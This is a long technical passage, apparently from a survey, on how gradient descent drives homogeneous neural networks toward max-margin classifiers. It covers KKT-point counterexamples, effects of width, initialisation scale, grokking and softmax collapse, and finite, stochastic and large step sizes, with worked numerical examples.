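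Vardi and colleagues stress that such starts occur with positive probability under standard random initialisation, and that slightly moving the examples does not change the result. But if each unit starts in a uniformly random direction and each output weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the two units take the roles of units 1 and 2, in either order, only about 0.6% of the time. In this family of examples, the probability falls as the outcome gets worse, to about 1 in 100,000 for h = 0.01.

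### Results by architecture

Vardi and colleagues analyzed many combinations of architecture and activation. In the table, "global" means the limit of gradient flow is always a global optimum of the max-margin problem. "Local" means the limit is always a local optimum but may not be global, and "neither" means that for some dataset and initialization it is not even a local optimum. All the results assume that training reaches the late phase.

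| Network | Condition on the limit | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | None | Global | Neither |
| Two layers, no shared weights | None | Neither | Neither |
| Two layers, no shared weights | No unit has zero incoming weights | Global | Neither |
| Two layers, no shared weights | No unit has zero input on any training example | Global | Local |
| Two layers, shared weights | No unit has zero input on any training example | Neither | Neither |
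| Three or more layers, no shared weights | No unit has zero input on any training example | Neither | Neither |

The networks without shared weights may have missing connections, so they include diagonal networks. The negative result for fully connected ReLU networks is the two-unit example. The positive result for fully connected linear networks follows from the known limits for β and the alignment of the layers.

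For two-layer ReLU networks, ruling out zero units does not guarantee a maximum margin. Suppose there are four positive examples, (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and four units that each start in the direction of a different example. By symmetry the units keep these directions, and the limit, scaled so that every output is 1, has squared norm 8 with every unit nonzero. But each unit has an input of zero on two of the examples, where the ReLU function has its kink. If all four units rotate slightly in the same direction, each becomes active on one neighbouring example, so all four can be shorter. With w₁ = (0.1, 0.9) and the others rotated to match, every output is still 1 and the squared norm is 7.28.

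If no unit has zero input on any example, small changes to the weights cannot switch a unit on or off. The network then behaves like a linear one near the limit, so the convex argument shows that the limit is a local optimum. A different pattern of active units may still give a better solution.

Shared weights cause a different failure. Vardi and colleagues apply one filter w to two patches of the input, (4, 1/√2) and (−4, 1/√2), and add the results with output weights v. In the framework of Yun and colleagues, the output is vᵀMw, where the rows of M are the patches, and training can converge only to a pair of singular vectors of M. The singular values here are 5.66 and 1. Training that starts at w = (0, 1) with equal output weights is already on the pair with singular value 1 and stays on it. The squared norm at margin 1 is 2 divided by the singular value, so training ends at 2 instead of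 the minimum, 0.35.

The counterexample for deeper networks is a diagonal network trained on the positive example (1, 1), with all weights starting at 1. By symmetry, the two chains of weights stay equal during training. With three layers, the limit scaled to margin 1 has squared norm 3.78, while a solution that uses only one chain reaches the same margin with squared norm 3.

Both failures require starting weights with an exact symmetry. Apart from the two-unit ReLU example, Vardi and colleagues do not estimate how likely a random start is to end badly. In a diagonal network of depth 2, any nonzero u₁, however small, eventually leads the flow away from the bad point. But at depth 3, the earlier example with input (1, 2) ends at the worse classifier, (1, 0), from a wide range of starting weights. That classifier is a local optimum of the norm, so changing the starting weights slightly does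 not help.

Every linear network in the table, including deep ones with shared weights, still satisfies a weaker guarantee that each layer is globally optimal given the others. If the other layers stay fixed, the output is linear in the remaining layer, so the max-margin problem for that layer is convex. Improving the solution therefore requires changing at least two layers at once. In the diagonal example at (0, 1), making one weight of the empty chain nonzero doesn't change the output, because the other weight is still zero. In ReLU networks, a layer is guaranteed to be locally optimal given the others if no unit in that layer or above it has zero input on any training example.

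### Wider networks keep the bad points

Adding hidden units does not remove bad KKT points. Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2025) prove this in *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem* by splitting units. They replace a ReLU unit that has incoming weights w and output weight v with k units that have weights cᵢw and cᵢv, where the cᵢ are non-negative and their squares add up to 1. Each new unit contributes cᵢ² times the original unit's output, so the network's output is unchanged, and so is the norm of its weights. The gradients are scaled by the same cᵢ as the weights. Every KKT point of the narrow network therefore becomes a KKT point of the wide one, with the same normalised margin. The result also holds for any hidden layer of a deep network, and repeated splitting gives any larger width.

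The best achievable margin can rise with width, so splitting the units of an optimal solution can give a poor solution for the wider network. In the example with inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), a network with a single hidden unit has to use it for both examples, and its best solution is w = (0, 2) and v = 2, with squared norm 8. Splitting this unit with c = (1, 0) gives the bad two-unit solution of Vardi and colleagues. Splitting it evenly gives two units with w = (0, √2) and v = √2. This is a local optimum because both units stay active on both examples after small changes, and while they do, they can't do better than the single unit. Its squared norm is still 8, compared with 3.88 for the global optimum.

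Zhang and colleagues also show that if the wide network starts from a split version of the narrow network's weights, its weights remain a split version of the narrow network's throughout gradient flow, and any limit directions correspond. A random start almost never has this exact form, so the theorem doesn't establish how often wide networks end at solutions inherited from narrow ones.

### Infinite width and a start in every direction

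Width can also help by making it likely that at least one unit starts in each useful direction. Chizat and Bach (2020) showed in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* that with infinitely many units this can lead to the global optimum.

The analysis covers networks whose output is an average of terms φ(w, x), one for each unit, where w holds all of that unit's weights and φ has degree 2 in w. A unit of length r and direction θ contributes r²φ(θ, x). The network's function therefore depends only on how the total squared length is distributed over directions, and it is linear in that distribution. Maximising the margin over all distributions with total 1 is a convex problem, unlike maximising it over the weights of a finite network. The smallest total that produces a given function is its variation norm, so the solution is the max-margin classifier for this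 norm.

The flow solves the problem through competition between units. Let pᵢ be the weight that example i has in the gradient, and define

G(θ) = Σ pᵢyᵢφ(θ, xᵢ).

By Euler's theorem, ln r grows at the rate 2G(θ) for each unit, while the unit's direction moves uphill on G. If the weights pᵢ converge, the units near the maximum of G grow exponentially faster than the rest and end up with all the squared length. The optimality condition of the convex problem is that the whole distribution lies on the maximisers of G, with pᵢ nonzero only for the support vectors. This condition also requires that no unused direction has a higher G, which the KKT conditions do not check.

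The argument fails if no unit starts near the maximum of G, as in the diagonal example when u₁ is zero. The theorem therefore requires the initial units to cover every direction, which a Gaussian initialisation does. The other conditions are more restrictive:

- The relative weights of the examples and the distribution over directions must converge. Chizat and Bach assume this and list its proof as an open problem.
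- The function φ must be differentiable with a Lipschitz gradient, so the theorem covers squared ReLU units but not ReLU units.
- The theorem gives no rate, either in training time or in the number of units.

For finite networks, the result implies only that the normalised margin approaches the optimum as both width and time go to infinity, in either order. Chizat and Bach have a partial theorem for ReLU networks trained on a continuous distribution of inputs instead of a finite dataset, but it needs an extra regularity assumption that they consider arguably too strong. If the units' directions stay fixed and only their lengths change, they prove that the margin gap shrinks like ln t/√t. Fixing the directions is a serious restriction because, in high dimensions, a network can need exponentially many fixed directions to represent a function that a few trainable units could express.

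In experiments with 1,000 ReLU units, they compared training both layers with training only the output layer, which leads to a support vector machine with a fixed kernel. On two-dimensional data, training both layers gave decision boundaries made of straight pieces, while training only the output layer gave smooth ones. When they added coordinates unrelated to the class, training both layers gave a lower test error. Their bound on the test error is consistent with this. If r directions suffice to separate the classes, the exponent describing the problem's difficulty depends on r for the variation-norm classifier, but on the full input dimension for the kernel classifier. The bound applies to the true max-margin classifier, so it does not cover a network that ends at a poor KKT point.

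Ji and Telgarsky gave a version of Chizat and Bach's result for finite networks of degree 2 with locally Lipschitz gradients. Their theorems on directional convergence and alignment remove the need for much of what Chizat and Bach assumed. But the result still relies on an assumption from the infinite-width setting, that the units cover the possible directions. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) points out that covering them requires exponentially large width.

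### Symmetric data

*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* shows that gradient flow on two-layer leaky ReLU networks converges to the global max-margin solution, which is a linear classifier, if the starting weights are small enough and the data is linearly separable and symmetric. Symmetric means that whenever the dataset contains x with label y, it also contains −x with label −y. This result restricts the data instead of requiring large width.

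A short calculation shows why no nonlinear classifier can do better. Let φ(z) equal z for positive z and αz for negative z, with α between 0 and 1, so that φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + α)z. If the network has margin at least 1 on both x and −x, adding the two constraints gives

(1 + α) y β·x ≥ 2, where β = Σ vⱼwⱼ.

So β must satisfy a linear margin constraint. The squared norm of the weights is at least 2‖β‖, which is at least 4/((1 + α)γ), where γ is the best linear margin. Two units pointing in opposite directions, with output weights of opposite sign, compute a linear function and attain this bound.

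Symmetry also simplifies the start of training. While the outputs are close to zero, all examples have nearly the same weight in the gradient. Each pair x and −x then contributes (1 + α)yx to the gradient for a unit's incoming weights, up to a factor of vⱼ, whatever the direction of those weights. Units with positive output weights therefore turn towards Σ yᵢxᵢ, and those with negative output weights turn the opposite way at the same rate, so the network soon behaves like one with two opposite units.

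The output weights must include both signs at the start. If the signs of m units are random, they are all the same with probability 2^(1−m), and the network can then need a much larger norm to reach the same margin. For the inputs 1 and −1 with α = 0.1, a network with only positive output weights needs a squared norm of 20 to reach margin 1, while two units with output weights of opposite sign need 3.64.

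Without symmetry, this guarantee can fail. Units with one sign of output weight can grow faster than the others, and they dominate more completely when the starting weights are smaller. If all the dominant units point the same way, the decision boundary is linear, even if a nonlinear one would have a larger margin. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* shows that adding three examples to a linearly separable dataset can make gradient flow converge to a linear classifier with a suboptimal margin.

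The paper also constructs a KKT point with a suboptimal margin for ordinary ReLU units. Vardi and colleagues observe that gradient flow cannot reach that point from any initialization, so its existence alone does not show that training can converge to a suboptimal margin.

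## How initialisation and training time decide which bias is seen

The KKT theorem describes the limit of training, but a run can stop long before getting near it. In the earlier two-layer diagonal network with the positive example (2, 1), the weights follow a parabola u₁ = c u₂², which eventually turns towards the better of the two KKT points if c is positive. If training starts at u = (0.01, 1), then c = 0.01, and the two weights become equal only at u = (100, 100), where the output is 30,000 and the exponential loss is e^(−30,000), or about 10^(−13,029). Gradient flow takes roughly 10^(13,023) units of time to reach this point, where the normalised margin is still only 1.5, halfway between its values at the two KKT points.

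A computer running this calculation would stall much earlier. The smallest positive number in standard 64-bit arithmetic is about 5 × 10^(−324), so the loss and its gradient round to zero once the output passes 745. This happens near u = (6.6, 25.7), with a normalised margin of 1.06. The margin rises throughout the run, as the theory requires, but the final classifier is close to the worse KKT point.

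By contrast, shrinking the starting weights without changing their direction lowers the output at which they become equal. Starting from k times (0.01, 1), the weights become equal at (100k, 100k), where the output is 30,000k².

| Starting weights | Where the weights become equal | Loss at that point |
|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 1) | (100, 100) | 10^(−13,029) |
| (0.001, 0.1) | (10, 10) | 10^(−130) |
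| (0.0001, 0.01) | (1, 1) | 0.05 |
| (0.000001, 0.0001) | (0.01, 0.01) | 0.9997 |

All four runs have the same limit, but it can't be observed in any feasible training time from the largest initialisation. When the initialisation is smallest, the weights change direction before the loss has visibly moved from 1.

### Large starting weights and the kernel regime

Multiplying all the starting weights of a degree-L network by α multiplies the gradient of each output by α^(L−1), because the gradient has degree L − 1 in the weights. To change the outputs by m, the weights then have to move only a distance of order m/α^(L−1), which is a fraction of order m/α^L of their length.

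If this fraction is tiny, the gradients of the outputs hardly change during training. In this kernel regime, the network behaves like a linear classifier whose fixed features are the gradient vectors at the starting weights, and training moves it toward the support vector machine with the tangent kernel at those weights. If the fraction is large, the gradients change, so training also alters the features. Researchers call this the feature-learning or rich regime.

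With the squared loss, the outputs stop growing once they reach their targets, so a network initialised at a large enough scale stays in the kernel regime throughout training. The outputs never stop growing under an exponentially tailed loss, so the network eventually leaves the kernel regime from any finite initialisation. Reaching a loss of ε requires outputs of about ln(1/ε), so whether the network has left the kernel regime by that point depends on the ratio ln(1/ε)/α^L.

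### How low the loss has to go

Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) worked out this trade-off for diagonal networks in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*. Coordinate j of the classifier is βⱼ = pⱼ^L − qⱼ^L, and every p and q starts at α, so the classifier starts at zero for any α.

For two layers one can solve the flow by hand. The weights are pⱼ = α e^(2Gⱼ) and qⱼ = α e^(−2Gⱼ), so

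βⱼ = 2α² sinh(4Gⱼ),

where the vector G is a non-negative combination of the examples, with their labels as signs. While β is small compared with α², sinh(z) is nearly z and β is proportional to G, as in a single-layer classifier. Training then approaches the Euclidean max-margin direction. Once β is large compared with α², the sinh is nearly exponential, and modest differences between the coordinates of G become enormous ratios in β. This favours sparse classifiers and leads towards the ℓ₁ solution.

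On the example (2, 1), the ratio β₂/β₁ starts at 0.5, the Euclidean answer, and falls towards 0, the ℓ₁ answer. The loss at which it passes three values along the way depends heavily on α:

| α | β₂/β₁ = 0.49 | β₂/β₁ = 0.25 | β₂/β₁ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 3 × 10^(−14) | 10^(−354) |
| 10 | 10^(−90) | 10^(−1,354) | 10^(−35,434) |

Moroshko and colleagues proved that when α goes to infinity and ε to zero together, the result depends on how fast ln(1/ε) grows relative to α^L. If it grows more slowly, the result is the Euclidean max-margin classifier. If α^L/ln(1/ε) tends to a positive constant μ, the result minimises a penalty that behaves like a squared Euclidean norm on coordinates much smaller than μ and roughly like an ℓ₁ norm on much larger ones. If ln(1/ε) grows faster, the result minimises the ℓ₁ norm.

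The last two results also require that, after the network leaves the kernel regime, its output on every example that is not a support vector of the final classifier stays above the smallest output by a fixed factor. This condition often fails. On one dataset whose Euclidean and ℓ₁ solutions have different support vectors, the simulated path left the predicted one once μ fell below about 0.04. With three layers, runs from large weights first went to the Euclidean solution and stayed near the predicted path for a while, but then turned towards the ℓ_{2/3} solution.

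Their simulations used three examples in three dimensions and divided each gradient by the loss to speed up training. At initialisation scale α = 100, a two-layer network needed a loss of about 10^(−8,700) to move visibly away from the Euclidean solution. At α = 1, it needed a loss of about 10^(−434) to get close to the ℓ₁ solution. For a loss ε, the ln(1/ε) needed to come within a distance d of the ℓ₁ solution grows exponentially in 1/d with two layers, but only polynomially with more. At ordinary scales and losses, the classifiers matched neither the Euclidean nor the ℓ₁ solution.

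### Small starting weights settle on a direction first

With a small α, training can reach the feature-learning regime, but the weights start near the origin, where the gradients of a network of degree 2 or more vanish. Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations*, describe how the weights behave while they are still near the origin.

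Suppose the weights start at δw₀, where w₀ has length 1 and δ is small. The outputs are of order δ^L, so the slope of the loss at each example is almost the same as at an output of zero. For the logistic loss that slope has size ½ for every example. The weights therefore climb the function

N(u) = Σ yᵢ f(u; xᵢ),

which Kumar and Haupt call the neural correlation function. They proved that if δ is small enough, one of two things happens while the weights are still of order δ. Either their direction comes close to a KKT point of the problem of maximising N over weights of length 1, or the weights shrink to almost nothing even compared with δ. The starting direction w₀ decides which. The theorem covers networks of degree above 2 with locally Lipschitz gradients, which excludes ReLU, and earlier work had covered degree 2.

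Near the origin, every example has equal weight in the alignment, whereas late in training only the support vectors influence it. The early direction therefore need not be a KKT direction of the max-margin problem. With the single example (2, 1), the two problems coincide because N is just the output, which is why the run with the smallest initialisation in the first table turns towards the max-margin direction so early.

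Networks with smaller initial weights take longer to leave the origin. If the weights start at scale δ, a two-layer network takes time of order ln(1/δ), and a network of degree L > 2 takes time of order 1/δ^(L−2). Halving the initial weights of a four-layer linear network therefore quadruples this time.

*Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) describes how the weights move after they escape the origin. If the early direction is a strict local maximum of N and N is positive there, the weights escape along nearly the same path as they would if they had started exactly in that direction. The path typically leads to a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes but the loss can still fall. With the logistic loss, the saddle may lie at infinity.

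They illustrate this with the loss (w₁² − 4)² + (w₂² − 1)². From equal starting weights of size δ/√2, w₁ at first grows like e^(16t) and w₂ like e^(4t). With δ = 10^(−6), w₁ passes half its final value at t ≈ 0.9 and w₂ at t ≈ 3.4. In between, the flow stays near the saddle (2, 0) before moving to the minimum at (2, 1). The theorems cover the flow only up to this first saddle.

For feed-forward networks, Kumar and Haupt also give conditions under which weights that are negligible at the escape stay negligible until training reaches the saddle. In an experiment with 50 hidden units and a squared activation, the same few weights were large just before the escape and 5,000 steps later, at the next plateau of the loss. Small initial weights can therefore make a network sparse well before it fits the data, and long before any margin theorem applies.

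### How far finite runs get

Even for linear classifiers, it is hard to prove that the weights point in roughly the right direction within a reasonable time. Bao proved that, early in training, the cosine between the weights and the max-margin direction rises at least in proportion to ln ln t until it reaches a modest level guaranteed by the theorem. A larger starting norm delays this. Bao also proved an upper bound on the rise of the same ln ln t form, but the constants in the two bounds are far apart. If the best margin is 0.5 and the examples average 0.9 along the max-margin direction, the lower bound guarantees a rise in the cosine from 0 to 0.4 only after a time of more than 10^(300,000), even from tiny starting weights. The weights align much sooner in Bao's simulations, so the result is more informative about the form of the early phase than about its length.

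In 2019, Lyu and Li tested how far the margin of a deep network could grow in practice. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, in random batches of 100. With a constant learning rate (step size) of 0.01, the network fitted the training set after about 100 epochs. Its normalised margin, measured with the product of the layers' norms, then rose slowly to about 0.00018 by epoch 10,000.

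To offset the shrinking gradient, they also tried a learning rate inversely proportional to the current loss. After each epoch they raised the constant of proportionality if the loss had fallen, and otherwise lowered it and repeated the epoch. The margin ended more than six times higher:

| Epoch | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10^(−10) | 0.00006 | 99.3% |
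| 107 | 10^(−20) | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10^(−120) | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10^(−882) | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

Lyu and Li trained to losses too small for 64-bit numbers, so they stored the logarithm of the loss and worked with each batch's loss relative to the previous epoch's. The margin more than doubled as the loss fell from 10^(−120) to 10^(−882), and it had still not levelled off. Test accuracy did not improve, but robustness to small changes in the images did.

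### Grokking as a change of bias

On some tasks, long training matters much more. A network can fit its training set while doing no better than chance on new examples, then suddenly get nearly all of them right after many more steps. Researchers call this grokking and first saw it in 2022 on arithmetic tasks such as addition modulo a prime number.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, explain grokking as a switch from the kernel regime to margin maximisation. They analyse gradient flow with large starting weights, of scale α, and a small weight decay λ, which adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. Because this penalty is explicit, the late bias in their theorem is not strictly implicit, but it leads to the same max-margin problem.

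At first the weights fit the data with a tiny change of direction, while weight decay shrinks their length like αe^(−λt). The kernel regime lasts as long as this length is large, so it ends at about t = (ln α)/λ. With α = 100 and λ = 0.001, that is t ≈ 4,600. For smooth homogeneous networks whose output starts at zero, and any small c > 0, Lyu and colleagues proved two things in the limit of large α:

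- At time (1 − c)(ln α)/λ, the network classifies like the support vector machine with the tangent kernel at the start.
- At some time between (ln α)/λ and (1 + c)(ln α)/λ, its weights come close to the direction of a KKT point of the max-margin problem.

Weight decay makes the switch sharp because it shrinks the scale of the weights exponentially. Without it, ln(1/ε) has to grow to the order of α^L, and since the loss falls roughly like 1/t, this takes time exponential in α^L. In experiments on modular addition without weight decay, a two-layer ReLU network still generalised eventually, but gradually, and generalising could take exponentially longer than fitting the training set. With a weight decay of 10^(−4), the same kind of network fitted the training set within a million steps and jumped to perfect test accuracy after about ten times as many steps.

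Whether the switch helps depends on the data. Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer diagonal network on 256 examples with 100,000 coordinates each. Only three of the coordinates determined the label. The early Euclidean bias gave poor test accuracy, and the late ℓ₁ bias raised it to 100%. They then drew 32 examples from two classes that a non-sparse classifier separates with a wide Euclidean margin. Test accuracy reached 100% early and later fell to nearly 50%, a drop they call "misgrokking".

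### When rounding errors stop training

In many grokking experiments without weight decay, the network never generalises. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace this to rounding. Cross-entropy adds up the exponentials of all the class scores. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number to one about 2^23 times larger leaves the larger number unchanged, so once the correct class's score exceeds every other by about 16 (about 36 in 64-bit arithmetic), the computed sum equals its largest term. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is its gradient with respect to the correct class's score. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes this absorption of small terms from underflow, in which an exponential is too small to represent.

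Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113. On datasets just large enough for generalisation to begin without weight decay, test accuracy stopped improving when collapse began, and it rose higher with 64-bit than with 32-bit arithmetic. On smaller datasets, collapse began before test accuracy improved at all. Setting the correct class's gradient to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way.

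The alignment that the margin theory predicts helps to cause the problem. After the networks had fitted the training data, Prieto and colleagues found cosines of up to 0.9 between the output layers' weights and their updates. Moving the weights in their current direction only scales up the outputs. They therefore removed the part of the gradient parallel to the weights, and gradient descent then reached full test accuracy on a subtraction task within 400 steps, with no delay after fitting.

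They also replaced the exponential in the loss with a function that grows linearly for positive scores and decays like 1/|z| for negative scores z. Networks trained with this loss, which they call StableMax, generalised without weight decay while their norms grew. This is weaker evidence for margin maximisation than the 64-bit runs, which keep the cross-entropy loss and change only the precision. If the correct class has score z and the others have −z, the StableMax loss falls only like 1/z², and with a loss that decays so slowly, even a linear classifier need not converge to the max-margin direction.

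## Finite steps and random batches

Most of the theorems above for homogeneous networks describe gradient flow. Real training takes finite steps, usually computed from a random batch of examples instead of the whole training set. Under gradient flow, a network that enters the late phase stays there, but with finite steps or random batches it does not automatically stay.

### When a step can raise the loss

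For gradient descent with step size η, the standard substitute is the descent lemma. If the curvature of the loss (its second derivative along any direction) is at most β between the old and new weights, then

R(new) ≤ R(old) − η(1 − ηβ/2)‖∇R‖².

The loss therefore falls whenever η is below 2/β. The gain from following the gradient is proportional to η, while the error from curvature is proportional to η², so the gain outweighs the error when the step is small enough.

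A ReLU network has no such β, because its gradient jumps where a unit switches on or off. For example, two ReLU units can compute |w|, and a gradient step of length η from w = η/4 lands at −3η/4, where |w| is three times as large. Shrinking η doesn't help, because the error and the expected decrease are both proportional to η. Lyu and Li knew of no replacement for the descent lemma here, so their theorem for finite steps requires outputs with continuous second derivatives, except where all the weights are zero. Deep linear networks and networks with cubed ReLU units qualify, but networks with ordinary or squared ReLU units do not.

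### A margin that rises at every step

Suppose the loss is exponential and the total loss R is below 1 at some step t₀. The curvature of R is at most of order Rρ^(2L−2), where ρ is the norm of the weights. Late in training ρ^L is of order ln(1/R), so the curvature is at most of order R(ln(1/R))^(2−2/L). It vanishes as the loss falls, which leaves room for larger steps. Lyu and Li allow any step sizes that have an infinite sum and satisfy

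η ≤ constant / (R (ln(1/R))^(3−2/L)).

A small enough constant step size η always meets the condition. In a two-layer network, the upper limit on η rises by a factor of four million as the loss falls from 10^(−2) to 10^(−10).

Compared with gradient flow, a finite step increases the norm slightly more and lowers the loss slightly less. Either error could reduce the smoothed margin γ̃ = ln(1/R)/ρ^L. Lyu and Li therefore use a modified margin γ̂, which once the loss is small equals

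γ̂ = γ̃ exp(−a/u − a/(2Lu²)), where u = ln(1/R) and a = ln(1/R(t₀)).

The exponential factor rises towards 1 as the loss falls, and this increase offsets the errors from the finite steps. The sum of these errors is finite because the rule for η contains one more factor of ln(1/R) than the curvature. For a two-layer network with R(t₀) = 1/e, the exponential factor is 0.80 at a loss of 10^(−2) and 0.96 at 10^(−10).

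Lyu and Li proved that γ̂ never decreases from one step to the next and increases whenever the direction of the weights changes. As under gradient flow, the loss tends to zero and every limit direction, rescaled to margin 1, is a KKT point. The rates are also the same, with time replaced by T, the sum of the step sizes.

With a constant step, T is proportional to the number of steps k, so ln(1/R) grows like ln k. With the largest steps the rule allows, each step increases T by T/ln T, up to a constant factor, so ln(1/R) grows like √k. In the earlier MNIST run with a loss-based learning rate, ln(1/R) grew faster, roughly like the number of epochs to the power 0.8. That run used random batches, which this theorem does not cover.

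Since the limit on η grows without bound, even a large fixed step can satisfy the rule if the network first reaches a low enough loss with a reasonable margin. Similarly, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* extends its theorems on margin growth and directional convergence for nearly homogeneous networks to gradient descent with an arbitrarily large step size, under additional technical conditions. The limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions of a max-margin problem.

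### Why random batches need not change the limit

Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a randomly chosen batch, which makes the steps noisy. Once the network classifies every example correctly and its margins keep growing, each example's gradient shrinks, and so does the noise. The noise therefore doesn't keep the weights moving around at random, even with a constant step size.

In the earlier linear problem with positive examples (1, 0) and (0, 2), suppose each step uses one randomly picked example and the exponential loss. Each example moves only its own weight, so after k steps split evenly between the examples, w₁ is about ln(ηk/2) and w₂ is about ½ ln(2ηk). If the first example happens to get 60% of the picks instead, w₁ is about 0.18 larger and w₂ about 0.11 smaller. These shifts become negligible as ln k grows, so the direction still converges to that of the max-margin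 solution, (1, ½). Nacson, Srebro and Soudry proved in 2019 that stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size behaves like full gradient descent for linear classifiers on separable data.

Schechtman and Schreuder, in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, extended the theory to homogeneous networks with ReLU units. They track the direction u = θ/ρ, which moves on the unit sphere. Rescaling each update gives

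u(k+1) = u(k) + s(k)(g(k) + noise) + an error of order s(k)².

The effective step s(k) is proportional to ηρ^(L−2) times the sum of the absolute values of the loss's derivatives at the training examples. The vector g(k) is the component of a weighted average of the output gradients perpendicular to u(k). As the norm grows, the weight concentrates on the examples with the smallest outputs. The noise stays bounded and has mean zero given the past.

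The updates are therefore a noisy version of Euler's method, which solves a differential equation in small steps. This equation describes a flow on the sphere that increases the normalised margin itself, so the proof needs no smoothed version. Although η is constant, s(k) tends to zero, which lets the noise average out. The effective steps have an infinite sum, so the direction cannot stop changing merely because the steps have become small.

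Schechtman and Schreuder proved that, with probability 1, the normalised margin converges to a positive limit and the distance from u(k) to the set of critical points of the flow tends to zero. For the substitute gradients defined earlier for ReLU networks, these critical points are exactly the KKT directions. Like Lyu and Li's theorem, this result does not rule out the direction drifting among them forever.

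The theorem also covers the gradients that software computes, which can differ from these substitutes. For example, max(0, w) − max(0, −w) equals w, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but software that assigns ReLU a slope of 0 at zero computes a slope of 0 for the whole expression at w = 0. With such gradients, the set of critical points can be larger.

### The assumption that replaces a step-size limit

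Schechtman and Schreuder's theorem requires an exponential or logistic loss and a locally Lipschitz, definable network. It puts no limit on the constant step size, but it assumes that, with probability 1, the normalised margin eventually stays above some positive number. For gradient flow, this follows once the loss falls below the late-phase threshold. No such argument exists for random batches and ReLU units, because a later step could undo the correct classification.

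Another version of the result allows the normalised margin to shrink towards zero, provided the norm still grows and the gradients vanish fast enough. With random batches, this version requires step sizes that decrease at a suitable rate. If the limiting margin is zero, the limit directions are critical points of the margin on the sphere but need not be KKT directions of the max-margin problem.

### Steps large enough to make the loss oscillate

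Networks often train successfully with steps that violate the condition in the descent lemma. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so if λ exceeds 2/η, the weights overshoot further each time. The sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights. Training is at the edge of stability when it continues with the sharpness around or above 2/η and the loss oscillates but falls in the long run.

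For linear classifiers with the logistic loss, the margin result survives any constant step size. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved this for separable data whose support vectors span the data and have positive multipliers. Let γ be the best normalised margin. After t steps from zero, the component of the weights along the max-margin direction is at least

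(ln t + ln(ηγ²/2))/γ,

while the perpendicular component stays bounded. The loss is at most of order 1/t, and the error in the direction is of order 1/ln t, the same rates as for small steps. In the bound above, a step ten times larger is worth ten times as many steps. However, the constants in the rates can grow exponentially with η.

For two positive examples, (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1), the max-margin direction is (1, 0). The curvature of the total logistic loss never exceeds ½, so the descent lemma guarantees a falling loss only for η below 4. With η = 20 and starting weights (0, 1), the loss begins 1.6, 7.4, 10.1, 5.9, 8.5. The second weight changes sign at every step, and the classifier keeps misclassifying one of the two examples. But each mistake also increases the first weight, by about 4 at first. After 11 steps the weights are about (41.9, −4.9), and the classifier gets both examples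 right. The loss is then 0.03 and falls steadily from there.

The logistic loss makes this possible because its slope never exceeds 1 in size, which limits how far one step can move the second weight. The exponential loss has no such limit, and from the same starting weights with η = 4, the loss grows from 3.1 to about 2,700 and then to about 10^4530. Wu and colleagues proved that in this example the loss diverges and the direction never converges to the max-margin direction. At every step, one data point is misclassified, so Schechtman and Schreuder's assumption about the margin fails, and their theorem does not guarantee that every step size works, even for a linear classifier.

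There is less theory for networks. According to *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Cai and colleagues proved in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks* (2024) that gradient descent improves the margin when the network is nearly homogeneous of degree 1. A two-layer network with ReLU-like units meets this condition if training changes only its first layer. Wu and colleagues also trained a four-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images. The loss oscillated with a step size of 0.1, but test accuracy was better than with a step size of 0.01, which lowered the loss steadily.

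### What large steps leave behind

Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, explain how the oscillations end. Their simplest example is the loss e^(−x)y², which has curvature 2e^(−x) in the y direction. When this curvature exceeds 2/η, y changes sign and grows in magnitude at each step. But x increases by ηe^(−x)y² per step, so larger oscillations make x increase faster, which lowers the curvature until the oscillations shrink.

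They proved similar behaviour for the logistic and cross-entropy losses on symmetric data. In the two-class case, each positive example has a negative mirror image on the other side of the max-margin boundary. The steps must be large enough to start the oscillations but small enough to keep them within a limited distance of the max-margin line. The weights advance along the max-margin direction at least linearly with the number of steps while the oscillations last, and at least logarithmically afterwards.

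The final direction is still the max-margin one, but the step size can affect how close the weights are to it at any finite time. As with small steps, examples other than the support vectors move the weights by only a finite total amount late in training. If a direction perpendicular to the max-margin one affects only the outputs of those examples, this movement may not undo the displacement that the oscillations left along it. The displacement then becomes negligible only because the component along the max-margin direction keeps growing, like ln t. The theorem of Wu and colleagues excludes this case by requiring the support vectors to span the data.

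In a simulation of this case, Tarmoun and colleagues used step sizes of 1 to 3 times the stability limit at the start. Larger steps left the solution at a larger angle to the max-margin direction. On other datasets, larger steps can leave it at a smaller angle, or the effect can reverse as the step size grows.

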